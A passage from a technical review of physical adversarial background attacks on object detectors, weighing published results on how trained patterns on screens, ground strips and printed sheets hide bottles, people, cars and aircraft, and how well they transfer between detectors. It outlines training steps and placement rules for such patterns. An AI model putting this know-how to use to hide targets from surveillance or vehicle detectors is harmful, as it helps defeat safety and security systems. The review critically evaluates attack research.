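| Detection rate without smoothness term | 0.762 | 0.573 | 0.420 | 0.322 | 0.185 |
| Detection rate with smoothness term | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

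At the usual threshold of 0.25, the detector found the bottle in 57.3% of frames with the unsmoothed pattern and in none with the smoothed one. Against random noise, the five sizes of YOLOv5 found it in 81% to 93% of frames. The unsmoothed pattern seems to retain some of its trained effect, but the camera removes much of it, as the blur calculation suggests.

Yuan and Zhang found a much smaller benefit. In their tests, a stronger total variation penalty improved patches slightly at some distances and angles but hardly changed the range of views in which the patches worked. This may be because their training already included blur, noise and reduced resolution, which discourage fine detail even without the penalty. The test setup could also explain the result. They inserted the patches digitally into computer-generated views of a scene, so the test left out some of the losses from printing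 and real lenses that smoothing is meant to prevent. The same limitation applies to their finding that a penalty on unprintable colours made little difference.

### Other objects on the screen

Lian and colleagues repeated the screen test with six other kinds of object. At a threshold of 0.25, YOLOv5's detection rate was 0 for the bottle, banana, orange and cup, 0.016 for a person, 0.020 for an apple and 0.045 for a car. Lowering the threshold to 0.15 raised the rate to 0.132 for the person and 0.168 for the car, but it stayed at 0 for the bottle, banana, orange and cup.

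The variety of objects supports the claim that the attack is universal, since training never singled out one class. It also suggests that the pattern overwhelms an object's features rather than imitating a particular scene, because few scenes would be equally unlikely to contain a banana, a cup and a person. However, the results for the additional objects have no noise control. YOLOv5 usually detected the bottle against noise, so noise alone probably doesn't explain detection rates this close to zero, but it could account for more of the effect on some objects than on others.

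### From a screen to an ordinary scene

The screen gives the attacker nearly ideal conditions because the target stands alone, the pattern surrounds it, and the screen faces the camera. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap between their camera and COCO results partly to many COCO objects appearing among other objects.

Filling the view also becomes impractical quickly as distance grows. At distance $D$, a camera with field of view $\theta$ sees a strip of width

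$$W = 2D\tan(\theta/2)$$

To fill the view of a 60-degree lens, the surface must be 1.2 metres wide at a distance of 1 metre, 12 metres at 10 metres and 35 metres at 30 metres. A smaller surface might be enough if it covers the area nearest the target. In the equal-weights model of a receptive field, where influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve, about 80% of the influence on the central cell comes from outside a 100 × 100 pixel object, and about 40% comes from outside a 200 × 200 pixel square around it. A surface that fills only the area between the object and the edge of that square controls about 40% of the influence, half as much as a full background. The screen tests did not vary how much of the picture the pattern filled, so they don't show whether the smaller surface would still hide the bottle.

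Viewing angle is the other large difference. To test patches from many positions, Yuan and Zhang rebuilt real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a patch to an object in the reconstruction and generated new views. They checked the method with printed patches in seven real scenes, using about 305 photographs per scene. For comparison, they also warped the patch and laid it over an image, which takes less work.

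| Distance and viewing angle | Success in real photographs | Success in 3D reconstruction | Success with image overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m, under 15° | 62.6% | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| Under 1 m, 45° or more | 0.2% | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| 1 to 3 m, under 15° | 60.7% | 63.7% | 44.5% |
| 3 m or more, under 15° | 24.7% | 42.2% | 13.9% |
| All views | 45.3% | 46.0% | 51.7% |

The real patch almost never worked when viewed from close up and well to the side, but the overlay predicted success in 60% of those views. The COCO background test is also an overlay, with the pattern lying flat in the image plane behind every object, so its results can't show how the pattern would perform on a wall filmed at an angle.

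The 3D reconstruction gives an overall success rate within a percentage point of the one from real photographs, but some of its errors cancel in that average. It overestimates success by 17 points from the front at three metres or more, so Yuan and Zhang rely on the method only at short and medium distances.

They then tested patches meant to make two recent detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, miss an object, using reconstructions of 59 scenes centred on a single object and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs. Because detectors also miss objects in difficult views without an attack, they subtracted the miss rate without the patch from the rate with it. The remaining effect shrank as the camera moved away from the view used in training. It shrank faster in the driving scenes, where signs are small and the car passes them on one side. The two detectors were also vulnerable from different positions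 in the same scene, so a successful test from one position is weak evidence that the patch will work from the next.

In a separate test on classifiers, patches lost almost all their effect when Yuan and Zhang moved them to another scene containing the same kind of object. This is less of a concern for a background attacker because each patch was made from a single view of one scene and aimed at a particular wrong label, whereas a universal background learns from thousands of images and only has to prevent a detection. A pattern that fills the view also replaces most of the scene, leaving little else that could affect the result. This advantage fades as the camera moves back and the room around the screen comes into view.

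A tester could use the reconstruction method to measure how quickly the trained pattern stops hiding objects as it fills less of the camera's view. The tester could put the pattern on a wall or a static screen in a reconstructed room, place an object in front of it and move the camera until the pattern covers only part of the view. Repeating the test with a plain surface and with an untrained pattern of equal smoothness would show how much of the effect comes from training at each camera position.

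## Transfer to detectors the attacker has not seen

An attacker rarely knows which detector a security camera or a car runs, so a background trained on a public detector has to transfer to an unknown one. Lian and colleagues tested this with every pairing of their 19 detectors, both on COCO images and with objects in front of the LED screen. On COCO, backgrounds lost most of their effect on detectors they weren't trained on, but some backgrounds shown on the screen hid a bottle from nearly every detector.

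### Why a pattern can work on a second detector

The linear approximation used earlier shows what two detectors must have in common. The attacker moves each background value against the sign of the first detector's gradient. This also lowers the second detector's score wherever its gradient has the same sign, and raises it wherever the sign is opposite. If all gradients are equally large and a fraction $q$ of the signs agree, the second detector's logit falls by

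$$\Delta_{\text{transfer}} = (2q - 1)\,\Delta_{\text{own}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{own}}$ is the drop from a background made for that detector. In the street photograph, such a background lowered the logit of the person's box by 4.6, from 2.94 to −1.65. If 60% of the signs agree, the transferred background lowers it by only 0.92, and the objectness is still 0.88. At 50% agreement, it does no better than random noise. But if the detector's own background could lower the logit by 25, a 60% agreement would be worth 5, which is enough to hide the person. Weak agreement can therefore suffice when the detector is very sensitive to its surroundings.

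Different detectors may respond similarly to a perturbation because many are trained on the same images, and many start from the same backbone, the part of the network that computes general image features. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that perturbations transferred between models with similar architectures, and between backbones of the same type but different depth. *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) studied posters on the road surface that make a car's 3D detector report objects that aren't there. The posters transferred better between detectors that shared a backbone, or that used the same method to turn camera images into a view from above.

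Transfer falls quickly as detector designs become less similar. *SwitchPatch* reports results for a context-dependent hiding attack in which the trigger sits apart from the patch. The trigger succeeded about 20% of the time when moved between YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and about 10% when moved from either of them to EfficientDet, another convolutional detector. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of patches against roadside pedestrian detectors, a patch trained on YOLOv5 succeeded 87% of the time against YOLOv2, but patches trained on YOLO models succeeded only 4% to 30% of the time against Faster R-CNN.

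Comparing existing detectors can't easily separate these causes, because two detectors usually differ in backbone, training data and output design at once. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses a cleaner design to study deepfake detection. It combines six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets into 60 detectors, and tests all 3,600 pairs. Testing a similar collection of object detectors would show which of these factors matters for backgrounds. Lian and colleagues' 19 detectors all recognise COCO's classes, so they were almost certainly trained on COCO, as was the attack. A detector trained on a company's private footage could respond differently.

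### Transfer on COCO

YOLOv5x scored 0.593 mAP with random noise as the background. Backgrounds trained on the 18 other detectors lowered its score to between 0.479 and 0.565, a drop of 0.028 to 0.114. The background trained on YOLOv5x itself lowered it by 0.332, so the transferred backgrounds had 8% to 34% as much effect.

The table gives the mAP each background removed beyond what noise removed, for three of the attacked detectors.

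| Background trained on | YOLOv5x | Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5x | 0.332 (own) | 0.024 | 0.015 |
| YOLOv5l | 0.114 | 0.026 | 0.016 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.065 | 0.089 (own) | 0.050 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 0.085 | 0.095 | 0.053 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.058 | 0.025 | 0.027 (own) |
| TOOD | 0.041 | 0.052 | 0.036 |
| SSD | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.032 |

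Lian and colleagues conclude from the COCO results that the attack "can transfer well between different models with different neural network structures". This conclusion is too generous, partly because they calculate the attack's success rate relative to the score on the original images rather than the score on random noise. By that formula, the YOLOv5n background has a success rate of 18% against YOLOv5x, but random noise alone has a success rate of 14%.

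Even the difference from noise may overstate the weakest results, because the trained patterns have a smoother texture than the noise. That texture could explain much of a drop of 0.028, though it hardly matters for a drop of 0.332.

Faster R-CNN behaves differently from YOLOv5x. The background trained on Cascade R-CNN, a close relative, hurt it slightly more than its own did. Most detectors outside the YOLO family usually come with the same ResNet backbone, which would fit the evidence that shared backbones help transfer, although the team doesn't list the backbones it used. The transfer is nearly complete mainly because Faster R-CNN's own background had little effect, lowering its score by only 0.089 more than noise did.

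Thirteen of the 18 other backgrounds hurt the Swin Transformer detector more than the one trained against it. Direct access to a detector should help the attacker, so training against Swin probably produced a poor pattern. A weak white-box result therefore does not prove that a detector is robust.

### Transfer on the screen

The screen test produced much larger effects, in both directions. The table shows how often five of the detectors found the bottle at a threshold of 0.25. The last column gives the average over every detector not used to train the background, or over all 19 detectors for noise.

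| Pattern on the screen | Faster R-CNN | Swin Transformer | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5x | FreeAnchor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.433 | 0.993 | 0.467 | 0.853 | 1.000 | 0.68 |
| Trained on SSD | 0.989 | 0.921 | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.90 |
| Trained on YOLOv5n | 0.914 | 0.930 | 0.579 | 0.595 | 0.950 | 0.69 |
| Trained on YOLOv5x | 0.683 | 0.124 | 0.032 | 0.000 (own) | 0.812 | 0.28 |
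| Trained on Faster R-CNN | 0.138 (own) | 0.043 | 0.007 | 0.030 | 0.411 | 0.11 |
| Trained on Swin Transformer | 0.011 | 0.043 (own) | 0.000 | 0.465 | 0.043 | 0.10 |
| Trained on VarifocalNet | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.032 | 0.212 | 0.01 |
| Trained on TOOD | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.201 | 0.01 |

TOOD and VarifocalNet are one-stage detectors. The TOOD background hid the bottle completely from 15 of the 18 other detectors, and the VarifocalNet background hid it completely from 14. Only FreeAnchor, which found the bottle in every frame against noise, still found it in about a fifth of frames.

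At the other extreme, the SSD background made the bottle easier for most other detectors to find. Thirteen of the other 18 found it more often in front of that background than in front of noise, and Faster R-CNN's detection rate rose from 0.433 to 0.989.

Transfer also depends on direction. YOLOv5x detected the bottle in 3% of frames with the background trained on Faster R-CNN, while Faster R-CNN detected it in 68% with the background trained on YOLOv5x. Of the six backgrounds trained on YOLO models, only the YOLOv3 one did better than noise against Faster R-CNN. This matches the weak transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN in *AdvSerial*. Within the YOLOv5 family, backgrounds seem to transfer better between models of similar size. With the background trained on the smallest model, the detection rate is 0.000 for that model and rises with model size to 0.063, 0.231, 0.487 and 0.595.

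Lian and colleagues are more cautious about this pattern than in their headline claims, saying that some backgrounds transfer well between detectors of similar structure but generalise poorly to others. That is right for several rows, but it doesn't explain why the TOOD background works on almost every detector.

That success is harder to explain given the COCO results, where the SSD background degraded YOLOv5x's performance slightly more than the TOOD background did. On the screen, the TOOD background hid the bottle from YOLOv5x in every frame, while the SSD background hid it in almost none. This may be because the bottle stood alone, unlike many COCO objects. The light from the screen may also have differed between patterns.

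The recordings could also account for some of the gap. All the detection rates for the SSD background are multiples of 1/177 after rounding, which suggests that the team ran all 19 detectors on one clip of 177 frames. If so, the 19 rates are not independent, and they would all be too high if the bottle was unusually easy to see in that clip. Chance differences between recordings probably don't explain the whole gap, since five backgrounds, trained on TOOD, VarifocalNet, RepPoints, FoveaBox and FSAF, all left the other detectors with average rates below 3%. But if the team filmed those five in one session, they could share conditions that made the bottle harder to detect. Filming all the patterns several times in random order, with the camera and bottle fixed, would show how much of the difference comes from the patterns.

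### Cars and people in a simulation

Lian and colleagues also placed a 3D car and a 3D person in Blender, a modelling program, to control distance, light and rotation. Each object turned through a full circle in a 360-frame clip. They compared their background with three camouflage textures, FCA, DTA and ACTIVE, which cover the target itself. According to *Universal Multi-view Black-box Attack against Object Detectors via Layout Optimization* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), FCA covers the whole vehicle, and DTA computes its texture with a network that approximates the rendering program. ACTIVE, from 2023, was designed to transfer between detectors.

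These are the detection rates at a threshold of 0.25. The first five columns of figures are for the car.

| Detector | Plain grey, no attack | DTA | FCA | ACTIVE | Background, car | Background, person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.000 | 0.050 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.892 | 0.875 | 0.853 | 0.161 | 0.911 | 0.617 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.903 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.417 | 0.803 | 0.917 |
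| YOLOv5m | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.986 | 0.853 | 1.000 |
| YOLOv5x | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.989 |
| SSD | 0.881 | 0.525 | 0.592 | 0.181 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Swin Transformer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.956 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The background hides the car from YOLOv3 in every frame and the person in 95% of frames. It has little effect on most of the other detectors, and SSD finds the car slightly more often against it than against plain grey. The team doesn't name the detector it used to train this background. The results suggest it was YOLOv3. If so, the near-perfect success against YOLOv3 is a white-box result, and only the results on the other detectors measure transfer.

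Lian and colleagues write that their attack matches the camouflages and has "even better attack efficacy and transferability". The car results only partly support this. Across the ten detectors, ACTIVE produced the lower detection rate on seven, the background on two, and they tied on one. Excluding YOLOv3, the background beat ACTIVE only on YOLOv5m. The background compares better with DTA and FCA, which had little effect on detectors other than SSD and the smaller YOLO models. For the person, the background was much stronger than all three camouflages against YOLOv3, but this is weak evidence about the camouflages because they are designed for vehicles.

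The detection rate at a single threshold may not show a partial effect. At a threshold of 0.55, YOLOv5x found the person in 52% of frames with the background and in all frames with noise, while YOLOv5m found the person in 35% and 96%. The background evidently lowers the confidence of the whole YOLO family, even where the person's score stays above the lower threshold. Faster R-CNN, Cascade R-CNN, SSD and the Swin Transformer detector found the person in every frame at every threshold tested.

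The team also painted the pattern on the target instead of behind it. YOLOv3 then found both the car and the person in every frame at 0.25. Covering both the target and the background did no better against YOLOv3 than covering the background alone. The pattern therefore works when it surrounds the target, as it was trained to do, and does not hide just any object it is painted on.

### Training one background on two detectors

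The team's remedy for weak transfer is to train a single background on two detectors. The program divides the pattern into a 4 × 4 grid, like a chessboard with 16 squares. It trains the eight "white" tiles on one detector and the eight "black" tiles on another, while keeping the idle tiles fixed:

$$P \leftarrow P \odot M_g + P^{(0)} \odot M_{rg}$$

Here $M_g$ is 1 on the tiles being trained and $M_{rg}$ is 1 on the rest, which take their values from a starting pattern $P^{(0)}$. The second stage swaps the two masks. If $P^{(0)}$ were the original random pattern in both stages, the second would erase what the first had trained, so the code presumably starts the second stage from the result of the first.

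In the linear approximation, each half of the combined background contributes half of what a full background from the same detector would. A third detector's logit should therefore fall by the average of the two transferred effects. In any one frame, this average can't exceed the larger of the two drops, but the combination can still hide an object in more frames than either background alone. Suppose hiding the bottle takes a drop of 4. One background gives drops of 7 and 2 in two frames, and the other gives 2 and 7. Each alone hides the bottle in one frame, while the combination gives a drop of 4.5 in both frames and hides it in both.

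The team tried two combinations on the screen. The averages below cover the 17 detectors that neither half used in training.

| First detector | Second detector | First alone | Second alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin Transformer | YOLOv5m | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.02 |
| Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5m | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.04 |

The gains are large for some detectors. YOLOv5x found the bottle in 47% of frames against the Swin Transformer background and 19% against the YOLOv5m one, but in under 2% against the combination. A few detectors found the bottle more often against the combination than against a single background. FreeAnchor's rate was 4% against the Swin Transformer background and 12% against the combination.

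These results support the method but don't show that an attacker needs it, since the background trained on TOOD alone averaged about 1%, which is at least as good as the result from combining two detectors. But an attacker who can't test the target doesn't know in advance which single detector will work best, so a combination may be safer. The team reports no combined results on COCO, where transfer was much weaker and an improvement would be more informative.

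Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe a related method, DE2PA, in *Dual Ensemble Enhanced Physical Attacks on Aerial Detection*. It uses masks to split a background patch into two segments and trains each on a different detector. They report better performance and transfer in scale-model scenes. Three of the six authors also worked on *Attack Anything*, so this work extends the same line of research to aerial images and isn't an independent replication.

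Another approach is to optimize every pixel against both detectors. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, add the losses from YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and adjust the weight of each loss during training. Their patches lie on the objects, and covering an object lowers accuracy somewhat by itself, but they include plain patches as controls. On COCO, SSD, which they didn't use in training, scored 52.1% mAP with a white patch, 32.1% with the trained patch, and 37.5% with an older patch trained only on a YOLOv5 model.

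That suggests a modest benefit from the second detector, although the two methods differ in other ways. The adjustable weights contributed almost nothing, since SSD's score was 32.2% without them. Nobody seems to have compared this approach with the chessboard grid on full backgrounds. The grid gives each detector only half the area, while the summed loss uses the whole area for both detectors but requires values that suit both.

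### Classification, segmentation and pose

The 2024 and 2025 versions of *Attack Anything* also claim that the background works across tasks. The team applied it to image classifiers, to segmentation models, which outline each object, and to pose models, which locate a person's joints. The classifiers included ResNet50, ResNet101, two EfficientNet models and a commercial service from Baidu. The segmentation and pose models came from the YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 families.

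All this evidence consists of example images. The team gives no accuracy for the classifiers, no overlap scores for the outlines and no error distances for the joints, so readers can't tell how often the attack works or how its effect compares with that of noise. The lack of a control matters most for classification, because Xiao and colleagues showed that ordinary photographs used as backgrounds can change a classifier's label. A changed label in front of a screen-sized pattern therefore doesn't show that training the pattern caused the change.

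Some transfer across tasks is still plausible. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* found that perturbations made for detection also disrupted segmentation, and vice versa, when the models had similar architectures. It concludes that the backbone matters more for transfer than the task. A YOLOv5 segmentation model shares much of its design with the YOLOv5 detector, so it is the easiest case for transfer. *Towards Cross-task Universal Perturbation against Black-box Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* proposes attacking both one-stage and two-stage detectors with universal perturbations trained on three ImageNet classifiers. Those perturbations are allowed to change the objects' own pixels, but a background attack is not.

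In the preprint, Lian and colleagues also claimed that the attack generalises across tasks. The abstract of the journal version claims only that it generalises "across diverse objects and models", and the title now refers to object detectors instead of neural networks in general. The narrower wording matches the measurements better.

### Transformers and detectors that take text prompts

The claim that backgrounds transfer from convolutional networks to transformers is based only on the Swin Transformer detector, which, unlike DETR, limits attention to small windows of the image. None of the 19 detectors is newer than 2021.

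Patch studies give mixed evidence about transfer to newer detectors. Jayasundara and colleagues note that attacks designed for convolutional detectors transfer poorly to detection transformers. *AdvSerial* found that patches trained on Deformable DETR succeeded about 74% of the time against YOLO models, while patches trained on YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time against Deformable DETR. If backgrounds transfer the same way, a transformer would be the better detector to train on. The background trained on Swin Transformer fits that idea because it hid the bottle from most of the convolutional detectors, but the background trained on TOOD, a convolutional detector, did too.

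No published study appears to test a full background attack on DETR or its successors, on open-vocabulary detectors such as Grounding DINO, or on vision-language models that locate objects. Researchers have studied other physical attacks on such models, as in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness in the Edge VLM Era* (2026).

Open-vocabulary detectors would pose an extra problem for the attacker because an operator can search for "person", "pedestrian" or "someone in a red coat". A background that lowers the score for one prompt may not lower it for the others. It would then have to work across prompts as well as images, unless it damages the image features before the detector compares them with the text.

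An attacker who can send images to the deployed detector and read its scores doesn't have to rely on transfer. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* describes PatchBandit, which adjusts a patch's position, texture and size under a fixed limit on queries. It targets YOLO, Faster R-CNN and the transformer detector YOLOS. PatchBandit uses the scores to estimate which changes will help, and this takes more queries as the number of values grows. A 60 × 60 patch has 10,800 colour values, while the background around the person in the street photograph has more than 40 times as many. An attacker could reduce the number of values by searching over coarse colour blocks, or start from a transferred background and use the queries only to improve it.

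## Attacks on aircraft and vehicles seen from above

A background attack avoids some of the obstacles it faces at street level when the camera looks down from a drone or satellite. The ground is mostly flat and faces the camera, so a pattern on it appears with little distortion and at almost the same distance as the target. The attacker also needs to cover only part of the view. A 60-degree lens at a height of 60 metres captures a strip 69 metres wide, but the few metres of ground around each car affect the detector most. Whoever controls a parking space or an airfield apron can cover that ground.

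Targets are small when seen from above, which limits the patches that can be placed on them. At 30 centimetres per pixel, a poster of 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car roof fills about 4 × 3 pixels, too few for a detailed pattern, and a much larger poster would cover the car. An airliner 40 metres long spans about 133 pixels at that resolution, and the apron around it has room for a pattern just as large. These attacks are also easier than the COCO background attacks, because each pattern has to hide only one class, either cars or aircraft.

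### Paper strips around a car

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, tested patches on the roofs of real cars and on the ground around them. They retrained YOLOv3 to find cars in overhead images, then filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 metres up, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. The roof patch was a sheet of about one square metre. The ground patch was three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid along three sides of the car, so a driver can park inside them without altering the car.

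The table shows how far each pattern lowered the car's objectness score on the side street. The real cars were parked in the sun.

| Test | Pattern on the roof | Pattern around the car |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted digitally, random pattern | 29% | 22% |
| Inserted digitally, trained pattern | 71% | 81% |
| Printed, grey car | 75% | 57% |
| Printed, white car | 72% | 25% |

The strips did better than the roof sheet in image files but worse on the street. With the grey car's reduction, a car that scores 0.90 without an attack would score 0.39, which hides it at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.25. With the white car's 25% reduction, it would score 0.67 and still be detected at both thresholds. A random pattern achieved an almost as large reduction, 22%, digitally. The team did not test random strips on the street, so training may have contributed very little to the white car's reduction.

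Two cars are too few to rank the placements, especially since roof sheets also gave uneven results. In the car park, one sheet lowered a blue car's score by 79%, while another lowered the white car's by only 25%. The team did not use the strips there because the cars were parked so close together that strips around one would have covered its neighbours.

In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) trained new patterns of the same shapes and also measured mAP. Trained strips cut mAP from 56.2% to 7.5%, and random strips cut it to 27.3%, so random strips produced about 59% of the drop that trained strips did. Strips on only two sides lowered objectness by 67% instead of 86%.

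They attribute the loss outdoors to the strips' dependence on an exact spatial relationship with the car. A small placement error or a change of viewpoint upsets that relationship, whereas a sheet on the roof moves with the car. This is plausible, but the 2026 study adds no new field test and explains outdoor figures that Du and colleagues had already published. The strips' narrowness could also matter, since each is only two pixels wide at 10 centimetres per pixel.

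Both studies conclude that simulating rain, snow and fog during training doesn't help the attack, but Woo and Lee's own results are less clear. Strips trained without simulated weather reduced objectness more (86% against 79%), while strips trained with it lowered mAP further, to 4.9% rather than 7.5%. The measures disagreed in the same way for the other two placements. This can happen because the average reduction in objectness can be large even when some cars keep a high score.

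### Patches on and beside aircraft

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, compared the two placements for aircraft, using ten detectors. Jiawei Lian and Shaohui Mei later worked on *Attack Anything* as well. Their 2022 method, adaptive-patch-based physical attack (APPA), scales a square patch to each aircraft. For an aircraft whose box is $w$ pixels wide and $h$ tall, the side of the patch and the distance between the two centres are

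$$\text{side} = \sqrt{r_s\, w h}, \qquad d = \frac{h}{r_d}$$

The attacker chooses the ratios $r_s$ and $r_d$. If $r_s$ is 1 and $r_d$ is 0.75, an aircraft with a box of 100 × 81 pixels gets a 90-pixel patch centred 108 pixels above the centre of the box, which leaves a gap of about 22 pixels between the patch and the box. In the on-target version, the patch sits at the centre of the box.

Training lowers the average objectness score of everything the detector reports, so in a picture of twenty aircraft, all twenty influence every training step. Du and colleagues lowered only the highest score in each image, so just one aircraft influenced each step.

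The scores below are average precision, counting each detector's own output on the clean images as correct, so every detector starts at 100%. Each trained patch is tested on the detector used to make it.

| Detector | Noise on the aircraft | Trained patch on the aircraft | Trained patch beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| YOLOv3 | 95.1% | 59.2% | 64.5% |
| YOLOv5n | 94.9% | 83.9% | 39.4% |
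| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| SSD | 75.7% | 25.1% | 44.6% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The patch beside the aircraft did more damage for seven of the ten detectors, including every size of YOLOv5. The smallest, YOLOv5n, lost most of its accuracy to a patch that didn't touch the target. This matters for drones, which tend to run small models because they carry limited computing hardware, as Chen and Chu (2024) point out in their review of the field, *On the adversarial robustness of aerial detection*.

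The table has no noise column for patches beside the aircraft. Lian and colleagues considered that control unnecessary because such a patch doesn't cover its target. But in tests by Du and colleagues, random strips that covered no part of the car still lowered its score by a fifth. On a crowded apron, a patch beside one aircraft can also cover the next. Training the patch may therefore not account for all of the drop in the last column.

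### A background with an aircraft-shaped hole

In *CBA* (Contextual Background Attack), Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved the patch from beside the aircraft to underneath it. They reasoned that patches work better when they are larger and closer to the aircraft, and that attention maps show detectors using the ground around an aircraft. A patch under the aircraft can be as large as the aircraft and touch its outline on every side without hiding any of it.

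Training such a sheet takes these steps:

1. Photograph a model aircraft on a black backdrop.
2. Run a program that separates the main object from its backdrop, and use the result as a mask of the aircraft.
3. Keep the photographed aircraft and fill everything outside its outline with the trainable pattern $P$.
4. Vary the size, rotation, lighting and noise of the resulting square.
5. Paste it beside each real aircraft in the training images, following the APPA rule for size and distance.
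6. Run the detector and average the objectness of everything it reports.
7. Change $P$ to lower that average, and repeat from step 3.

The photographed aircraft's own pixels never change. The loss also includes the usual total variation term.

Step 5 places the aircraft-shaped patch to one side of the real aircraft in the training images, although the finished sheet is meant to lie under an aircraft. The team first tried to fit the patch over the real aircraft, but these differ in shape and appear at different angles, so the outlines didn't match and the patch covered parts of the targets. Placing it to one side avoids this and gives the detector two kinds of aircraft to detect, the photographed one inside the pattern and the real ones outside it.

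Every aircraft that the detector reports has the same weight in the loss. Training with the photographed aircraft optimizes the pattern to work when it surrounds a target, but that target always has the same outline. The real aircraft vary in shape and direction, but the pattern is on only one side of them. Training on both could explain why a sheet made around one model also hides others. The team didn't train a version with only one of the two, so how much each contributes is unknown.

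### Eighteen model aircraft

To test the sheets, the team printed them on a colour laser printer and placed them under 18 model aircraft built at 1:400 scale. They trained 20 detectors on real aerial photographs and recorded each detector's average confidence over the 18 aircraft, counting anything below 0.2 as zero. The table gives results for eight of the detectors. The attacker trained on the detector under attack for the APPA patches and for the column headed "CBA, own".

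| Detector | No patch | APPA patch beside | CBA, own | CBA, trained on YOLOv5n | CBA, trained on YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.897 | 0.774 | 0.014 | 0.202 | 0.879 |
| YOLOv5n | 0.816 | 0.764 | 0.000 | (own) | 0.822 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.264 | 0.128 | 0.677 |
| Swin Transformer | 0.998 | 0.889 | 0.022 | 0.029 | 0.861 |
| Mask R-CNN | 0.933 | 0.743 | 0.126 | 0.208 | 0.697 |
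| RetinaNet | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.206 |
| FreeAnchor | 0.988 | 0.941 | 0.000 | 0.034 | 0.461 |
| VarifocalNet | 0.921 | 0.847 | 0.438 | 0.000 | 0.728 |

Ten of the detectors found none of the 18 aircraft when each was tested with the sheet trained against it. VarifocalNet did best against its own sheet, with an average confidence of 0.438, but the sheet trained on YOLOv5n reduced its confidence to zero, so the result isn't evidence that it is robust. Training directly against VarifocalNet produced a poor pattern, as it did with the Swin Transformer on COCO.

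For the YOLOv5n sheet, Lian and colleagues' detailed results list 16 detectors that the sheet wasn't trained on, all with an average confidence of 0.208 or less. The list leaves out three of the other YOLOv5 models. One of them, YOLOv5m, kept an average confidence of 0.391 in the full grid of results, which is less than half its confidence without a patch but nearly double the highest value in the list.

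Averages also hide differences between individual aircraft. *Contextual Adversarial Attack Against Aerial Detection in the Physical World*, an earlier conference paper by the same group (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports four detectors' confidence for each of the 18 model aircraft. Faster R-CNN's average was 0.264, but the attack hid eleven aircraft completely, with a confidence of zero, left three at about 0.3, and failed on four, which the detector still found with a confidence of at least 0.93.

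The tabletop test didn't include a sheet of random noise, so it can't directly separate the effect of the trained pattern from that of a garish background. The sheet trained on YOLOv2 provides a rough substitute. It hid every aircraft from YOLOv2 but left YOLOv3 at 0.879 and the four other YOLOv5 models with reported figures between 0.822 and 0.893, almost the same as with no sheet. A strange printed background alone evidently doesn't stop those detectors from finding aircraft. RetinaNet fell to 0.206 on that sheet, which could be due to either transfer or the unfamiliar surroundings. The team also placed APPA patches in the same position and at the same size as its own, and reports, based on example photographs, that they barely affected detection.

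Lian and colleagues suggest that YOLOv2 is too weak a detector for a pattern trained on it to learn enough to fool a stronger one. SSD is a counterexample. It dates from the same period and was also easy to attack, yet the sheet trained on it left all 19 other detectors at 0.343 or less. On the LED screen, however, only the background trained on SSD made the bottle easier to find. The best detector to train on in one setting may therefore be a poor choice in another.

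### Why the digital results are weaker

CBA was much less effective in the digital test, which used image files. The YOLOv5n pattern left that detector with 51% average precision, and the YOLOv3 pattern left 75%. APPA patches beside the aircraft were more effective than CBA on eight of the ten detectors when each detector was tested against the pattern made for it.

In the digital test, CBA squares lie beside the aircraft, as they do in training, and the photographed aircraft in the middle takes up space that an APPA patch can fill with pattern. In the tabletop test, the aircraft sits in the middle of the CBA sheet. The reversal is therefore mainly evidence that position matters, not that printing improves the attack. A digital test with the pattern under each aircraft would be a fairer comparison.

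The loss of effect after printing is easier to see with APPA, because its patch lies beside the target in both tests. Its YOLOv5n patch cut average precision to 39% in the digital test, but the printed patch lowered confidence on the table only from 0.816 to 0.764. Although the two tests used different measures and images, the printed patch kept little of its effect.

### Phantom aircraft and natural-looking ground

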